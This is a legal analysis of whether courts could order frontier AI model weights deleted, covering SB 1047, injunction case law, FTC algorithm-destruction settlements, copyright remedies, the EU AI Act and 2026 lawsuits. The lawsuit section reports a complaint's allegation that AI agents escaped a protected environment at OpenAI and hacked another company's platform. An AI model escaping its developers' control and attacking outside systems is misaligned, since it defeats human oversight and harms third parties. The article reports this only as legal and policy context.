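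Deletion makes more sense when keeping the weights is itself dangerous. The bill counted the theft or "escape" of weights as a safety incident. If a developer had lost a copy to thieves and then ignored a court order to fix its security, a judge could reasonably have concluded that the company should not hold the weights at all.

### Did the state have to show irreparable injury?

Calvin called the bar for an injunction "high but reachable when truly necessary" because California requires irreparable injury. That description fits disputes between private parties, but it understates a public enforcer's ability to get an injunction.

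The leading case involved IT Corporation, which had a permit to run a hazardous waste disposal site in Imperial County. The county accused the company of taking kinds of waste the permit did not cover. The county's planning director found that about 66 percent of the waste received over two months came from industries outside the permit. Before any trial, a judge ordered the company to stop taking waste outside the permit. The company appealed, arguing that the judge should have compared the harm to each side.

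In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, Chief Justice Bird (1983) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that when lawmakers ban an activity and specifically provide for injunctions against it, they have already decided that it does significant public harm. A public body therefore need only show that it will probably win at trial for the court to presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would cause it "grave or irreparable harm", the judge must weigh the actual harms on both sides together with the strength of the case.

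This rule would have applied to SB 1047, since the bill provided for injunctions and the Attorney General would have enforced it. The waste case concerned a county ordinance, but Bird drew on cases about state and federal statutes. The Attorney General would therefore not have had to prove a threat of irreparable injury to get a temporary order against selling a model. Showing a probable violation would have been enough, unless the developer could show that the order would cause it grave harm.

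The rule would have helped much less with deletion. IT Corporation could show only that it would lose revenue, and it could keep handling the waste its permit allowed. But a developer about to lose its weights could show irreparable harm almost by definition.

The rule also concerns preliminary injunctions, which last only until trial. Bird wrote that their purpose is "to minimize the harm which an erroneous interim decision may cause". If a judge had a model erased before trial and then found that the developer had obeyed the law, the judge could not undo the mistake. The law firm Severson describes a later decision in which the court extended the presumption to orders that, like a deletion order, require a company to act. The court noted that such orders are scrutinized more closely when they change the existing state of affairs, as deletion would.

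At trial, the Attorney General would have had to prove the violation before the judge could consider a permanent order. Where a statute provides for an injunction, California courts generally do not require separate proof of irreparable injury, but they do ask whether the wrong is likely to continue or recur. They should also fit the order to the wrong. The judge in the waste case stopped the unauthorised dumping but left the site open. Calvin's reassurance therefore holds up fairly well for deletion, but not for a temporary halt to sales.

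### Why losing the harm condition mattered

The enrolled version would have let a judge consider ordering deletion in a case with neither harm nor imminent danger. Under the July text, the judge would have had to refuse, even if deletion looked like the only order that would work.

But that judge could not have cited the July text to show that the legislature regarded deletion as an acceptable remedy. The judge would have had to justify the order from general principles, which discourage drastic orders when no one has been hurt. An Attorney General who wanted deletion would have been better off with the July text after a disaster and with the enrolled version before one. The August change widened the courts' discretion on paper, but it would probably have changed the result in few cases.

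### Models that companies have had to destroy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy algorithms since 2019. The FTC first did this to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively gathered data from Facebook users, ordering it to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company was bankrupt and did not contest the case.

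Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, settled with the FTC in 2021. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept photos from people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms built on that data.

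The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest of these to a safety case, because the agency objected to what the company's face-recognition system did to people and not only to where the data came from. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or accused people as a result. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them.

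None of these models cost nearly as much as a covered model. Most of the companies also agreed to the terms, so no judge had to decide whether the law allowed destroying a valuable model over a company's objection. The settlements show what a regulator can negotiate, but they are weaker evidence of what a court would impose on a developer that could afford to fight.

The link between the wrong and the remedy was also closer in cases where a company built a model from data it had no right to use, because keeping the model would let it benefit from the wrong. A frontier model trained on lawful data is not the product of a later failure to report an incident. The state would have had a stronger case against a developer that never wrote a safety protocol. SB 1047 required the protocol before training began, so the state could have argued that the developer should never have trained the model.

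### Copyright law goes further

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court, in its final judgment, order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. The defendant does not have to agree. The New York Times relied on this section when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, asking for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its work.

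Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 an English court held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The Munich court's reasoning would give a copyright owner a better starting point for demanding that a model be destroyed.

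In its 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it kept its models. It had to destroy only the files because the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, while downloading pirated copies to build a library was not.

### Would deletion ever be proportionate?

At unchanged prices, retraining a deleted model would cost at least ten times the enrolled version's maximum fine for a first violation, not counting sales lost in the meantime. A developer could have argued that a legislature that capped the fine so low did not intend judges to order the whole model deleted for the same violation. The Attorney General would have answered that the cap on fines is weak evidence of a limit on injunctions, because injunctions are meant to prevent harm rather than punish.

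Investors would have had reason to care about even a small chance of such an order, because the weights may be the most valuable thing an AI company owns. No one knows how much investment this would have deterred. If judges almost never ordered deletion, the expected loss would be small, and the main harm would come from not knowing how a particular judge might rule.

The case for deletion is that a company can restart a model it has stopped, and thieves can steal one it has stored. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger lasts as long as the file exists, and no fine could repair the damage. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Courts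 have a traditional reason to grant an injunction when money cannot make up for a loss.

Still, deleting a model would not stop the danger for good unless the court also forbade the developer to train a similar one. Deletion would also destroy evidence of what went wrong, and courts in AI cases have tended to want evidence kept. In May 2025, for example, a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

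A judge could also have chosen a milder order, such as stopping sales, requiring new safeguards, or having an independent custodian hold the weights offline. Offline custody would achieve most of what deletion does, and the court could reverse it if it proved mistaken. That leaves deletion for cases where nobody can be trusted to keep the weights safe, which are possible but should be rare.

### What newer laws let authorities do

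SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and its enforcement section doesn't mention shutdown or deletion. Most of the law's duties concern disclosure, so an order to erase a model would be an odd response to a violation.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and does not mention deletion either. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Separately, a much older general statute lets New York's Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law.

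The European Union's AI Act gives an authority the most direct power over a model. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission does not have to go to court first. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

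Withdrawing or recalling a model takes it away from customers but does not require the provider to erase its own copy, so even this power is closer to SB 1047's shutdown order than to its deletion order. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, though legal experts disagree about whether the act covers the incidents.

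### The lawsuit of November 2026

The enrolled version of SB 1047 also stated that it did not limit remedies under existing law. One such law, California's Unfair Competition Law, lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco under that law. The defendants were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

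Their complaint opens by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It argues that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices the complaint calls unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

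The nonprofits want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The second would bar them from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Neither order would require a company to delete an existing model, even though the plaintiffs believe the technology could kill everyone.

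Even a freeze will be hard to win. The presumption from the waste case applies only to government bodies, so private plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction would have to win on the ordinary comparison of harms. The Unfair Competition Law also requires them to have lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023 in a case brought by a doctors' association.

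Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction "considerably more difficult". That seems right, because proving that a technology is dangerous does not establish that an unfair-competition statute lets a judge halt its development. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that makes the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

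States have asked for narrower orders than deletion. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it sought a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. In October eight more states sued the company. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

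Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place. It announced the pause after Florida's filing, and no court had ordered it.
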